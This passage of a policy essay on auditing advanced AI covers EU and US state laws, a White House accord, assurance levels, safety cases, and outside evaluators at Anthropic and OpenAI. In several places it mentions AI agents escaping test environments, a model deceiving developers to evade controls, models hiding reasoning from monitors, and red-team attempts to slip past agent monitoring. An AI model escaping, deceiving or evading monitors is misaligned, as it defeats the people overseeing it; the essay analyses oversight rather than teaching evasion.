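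The Act sets no accuracy figure and leaves much of the method to the company. If the company declares 95% accuracy and customers get 88%, a regulator has a strong case that something is wrong. But the company chooses how to measure accuracy, and some outcomes can't be observed. For example, employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. The public has no general right to see the monitoring data. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

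Providers will have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like any list of incidents, these reports can't show how often a system fails.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, order a recall, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could use these powers to compare a developer's claims with what the model does, but it is not required to.

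### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model before releasing it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that under this law the government trusts companies to design their own risk management but can verify their claims.

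The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is the part most like an outcome check. Suppose a developer states that its agents can't escape from a test environment where they practise dangerous attacks, and one later escapes. The statement was wrong, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption would be hard to claim if the developer's logs already showed an escape when it made the statement. This resembles the standard for negligent falsehoods, applied to the company instead of the model.

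The law defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to evade its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so it may fall outside both definitions. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and widening the definition would be an obvious first step. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state will publish anonymized summaries.

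Two further California laws of 2026 deal with auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. A register can exclude auditors with bad records only if someone keeps those records. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license such auditors.

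Illinois is the first of these states to require the audits themselves. Under SB 315, developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the bill, likens the auditors to accounting firms and says they will verify safety protocols and legal compliance. That sounds mostly like a process audit. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it, though an auditor with good access might notice that the framework wasn't working.

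New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes the same check, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

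The outside assessment covers whether controls work as intended. An evaluator could test them by trying to get past them, or could count reading the policies and interviewing a few managers as the assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. The Accord also doesn't require the companies to publish the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

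In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a stricter definition, but the objection is correct. The signatories have agreed to meet and write standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already mentions a standard they could build on, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

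### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions. A report of no serious problems could come from an auditor who spent a week with a chatbot or from one who spent a year inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and covers the risks of the whole organization, including models that only its own staff use. AAL-3 and AAL-4 extend these requirements, and at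 AAL-4 auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out audits at either of these two levels, and they want researchers to develop the methods.

The levels measure how well an auditor can see the existing evidence, not how much of it there is. An auditor with perfect access who finds no dangerous errors in 10,000 uses of a model still can't support a claim that it makes only one such error in a million uses. A higher level also wouldn't show that an auditor's earlier conclusions had turned out right.

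Brundage and colleagues would use outcomes mainly after an audit, to decide whether its findings are still valid. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor for faster changes. If an auditor concluded in March that a monitoring system catches nearly all attempts to evade it, an escape it missed in May would cancel that conclusion without waiting for next year's audit. Most of the laws have no such automatic consequence.

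The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. The contributors would also hold auditors to rules that many would find inconvenient, such as disclosing financial ties and waiting before moving between an audit job and a job at an AI company.

### Safety cases that outcomes can refute

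A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractors had missed serious hazards, largely because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying and so took less care over the safety case.

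UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to look for evidence against their own safety case. They do this with *safety performance indicators*. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, describes such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to fix the vehicle or revise the argument.

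Waymo's safety case might claim, for example, that its taxis stop for school buses. The indicator would be the number of times they illegally pass one. The Austin school district's reports alone would have refuted the claim.

An AI developer could do the same for its monitoring software. Suppose the developer claims in its safety case that the monitor misses at most 5% of forbidden actions. Staff could plant 100 such actions among the agents' ordinary work and treat ten or more misses as a refutation. A monitor that misses exactly 5% would fail this test only about 3% of the time, while one that misses 15% would fail about 94% of the time. The planted actions must resemble real ones, a problem researchers also have when they plant faults in models.

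For a claim that allows no exceptions, such as "agents can't reach the internet", the threshold is a single event. If OpenAI had set such an indicator, its staff would have known in May 2026 which claim had failed and that work had to stop until somebody dealt with the failure.

UL 4600 leaves the thresholds to the developer, who also writes the argument and chooses the indicators. An outside assessor therefore has to check which claims have no indicator and whether any threshold is too loose to ever be crossed.

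### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

AI developers made their own arrangements for outside evaluation while lawmakers were still writing rules for auditors. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction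 without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators get less access under the three tiers Anthropic plans. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio started on this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

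Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and be financially independent of it. Anthropic withholds the models' design partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share the design when an important question depends on it. METR's team can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

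METR does not take payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. Its published account of its funding says it also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. Its funding puts it in a much better position than the Gujarat auditors, who depended on fees from the plants they inspected. But METR still needs developers' permission to do its work, and a developer can refuse to renew an arrangement even though it doesn't pay METR for evaluations.

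Anthropic compares the arrangement to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The legal difference seems even more important, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

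Much of METR's work so far has been reviewing arguments. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged the major claims in one of Anthropic's risk reports partly by whether the evidence provided adequately supported them. Some of that evidence was confidential, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models. Such a review can expose a weak argument before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't compare a forecast with the outcome.

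METR has also tested claims more directly. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and in October one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Because the evaluators knew what they had done, they could check whether the monitoring had detected it.

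### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, the day California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering the same kinds of material its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as needed for each assessment. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

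| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | Behaviour contrary to OpenAI's intentions in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results | One training run; a second assessment still to be agreed |
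| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Unlike the others, Goodfire has the main task of helping OpenAI find and fix problems, which is useful but closer to consulting than auditing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

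Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a safety case claim by claim. It will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outcome check best fits the claim that models have made no such attempts during internal use, since one confirmed attempt would refute it. But finding no attempts means little unless OpenAI can detect the reasoning behind them, because a model that successfully hid its reasoning would leave the same record as one that never made an attempt. Planted cases could help distinguish the two.

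Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are more restrictive than METR's with Anthropic. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers of the final report should probably look at those explanations first.

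Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves individual team members in many cases and that the access is much less than Altman promised. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the complaint, since it says in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz was glad to see the agreements and thought the evaluators were well chosen, but he noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

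OpenAI's evaluators will study the models but learn little about compliance. The state laws leave the opposite gap, since auditors in Illinois will check compliance and may learn little about the models.

OpenAI says that this is a first phase, that the evaluators helped design the procedures, and that nobody has yet agreed on standards for such work. It says the procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The security concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The agreements also go further than the earlier practice described in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, in which outside teams mostly ran their own tests on early versions of a model.

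### Capture and the October dismissals

An auditor is *captured* when it starts to serve the interests of the organization it examines. Lilian Edwards, a law professor emerita at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's employees was likely to lead to "cultural capture". She also expected redactions to depend on politics and commerce rather than technical judgement. Anthropic answers that it has given up the right to block unfavourable findings and that METR can complain in public.

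How well this works will depend on future cases. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA reported that Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, so outside pressure may have helped.

People also move between evaluators and developers. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence of bias. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to soften criticism of it now, and a ban on owning shares in developers can't remove that reason.

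Auditors need confidentiality as much as developers do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly. If an evaluator runs its questions on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them and train its next model to answer them. Evaluators who work in the developer's office on a company laptop should be particularly careful.

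Evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR.

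Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. In a letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right. Companies do need to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets.

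Whoever is right, OpenAI's staff now have a reason to be unsure which conversations are allowed, and employees who are unsure will probably say less to evaluators. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who keeps to it, would help both sides and make a real breach of the rules easier to prove.

### A hiring law that employers could ignore

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but little else. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain hiring software have needed an independent bias audit done within the past year and have had to publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75.

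The law sets no minimum acceptable ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software. It also doesn't require anyone to check whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, even though it couldn't identify good employees.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

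For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The interviewees said that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such software never reached the department. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

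### DNA software and its validation

Standards for forensic laboratories, by contrast, require tests with known answers. When a sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use software to estimate how much more likely the evidence is if a suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. Under American guidelines from 2015, laboratories should test such software on mixtures whose contributors they know. This is in effect an outcome check, done before the software is used in court cases.

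But the guidelines set no maximum error rate, and each laboratory chooses its own test samples. A laboratory can meet them by testing fairly simple mixtures and then use the software on a trace from four people. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. Laboratories had done many validation tests but had mostly kept the detailed results private.

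New York City's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, also shows how software can change after it has been validated. A state commission approved it in 2010 based on the laboratory's tests. The laboratory then changed the code so that the program sometimes left out part of the data. Nathan Adams, an expert for the defence, found the change when a judge let him read the code in 2016, and said it could affect results unpredictably. The laboratory defended the program, but replaced it with another for new cases from 2017. No rule required anyone to repeat the original tests on the changed version and publish how the results differed.

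AI developers change their models far more often, so they should have to repeat at least a sample of the tests after each update. Some commercial schemes are moving towards repeated testing. Desai describes a new one that combines a conventional security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

### Inspecting the auditors

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, draws on other industries to conclude that requiring audits achieves little unless the rules also settle who gets audited, who may do the auditing, what auditors can see and what happens after an audit. It recommends a national system for reporting harm from AI, so that auditors can investigate where problems occur instead of where a company invites them. It also recommends legal protection for outside auditors, a duty to respond to what they find, and an oversight board to approve auditors and help them get access.

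Few of the current instruments cover more than one or two of these points. Incident reports under SB 53 go to an emergency office that doesn't assign auditors. California's register covers who may audit but doesn't require anyone to give them access. In New York City, auditors depend on employers and vendors for data, and nobody has to act on the result. OpenAI's outside evaluators have better access to models than almost any before them, but OpenAI agreed on the scope of each assessment with them in advance.

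Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so accounting firms can't choose their inspector or bargain over the fee.

There is some evidence that such inspections improve audits. Several countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The inspectable firms issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The countries also differed in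 other ways, which he could only partly adjust for.

Inspectors who copied the PCAOB exactly would mostly check whether auditors had gathered enough evidence. Inspectors of AI audits could also repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, or send auditors models with planted faults. Staffing would be difficult because the inspectors would have to recruit from the same few people as the auditors and the developers. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

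The inspectors could also score the auditors' conclusions. Suppose ten developers each have one audit a year, and every auditor has to state the probability of a serious incident in the next twelve months. After five years there would be 50 forecasts. If every forecast was 5% and the auditors were right, we would expect two or three incidents. The chance of six or more would be only about 4%, compared with 78% if the true risk was 15%. This would work only if incidents were independent and somebody other than the developers recorded them. It would also take five years to judge the profession as a whole, and much longer to judge a single auditor.
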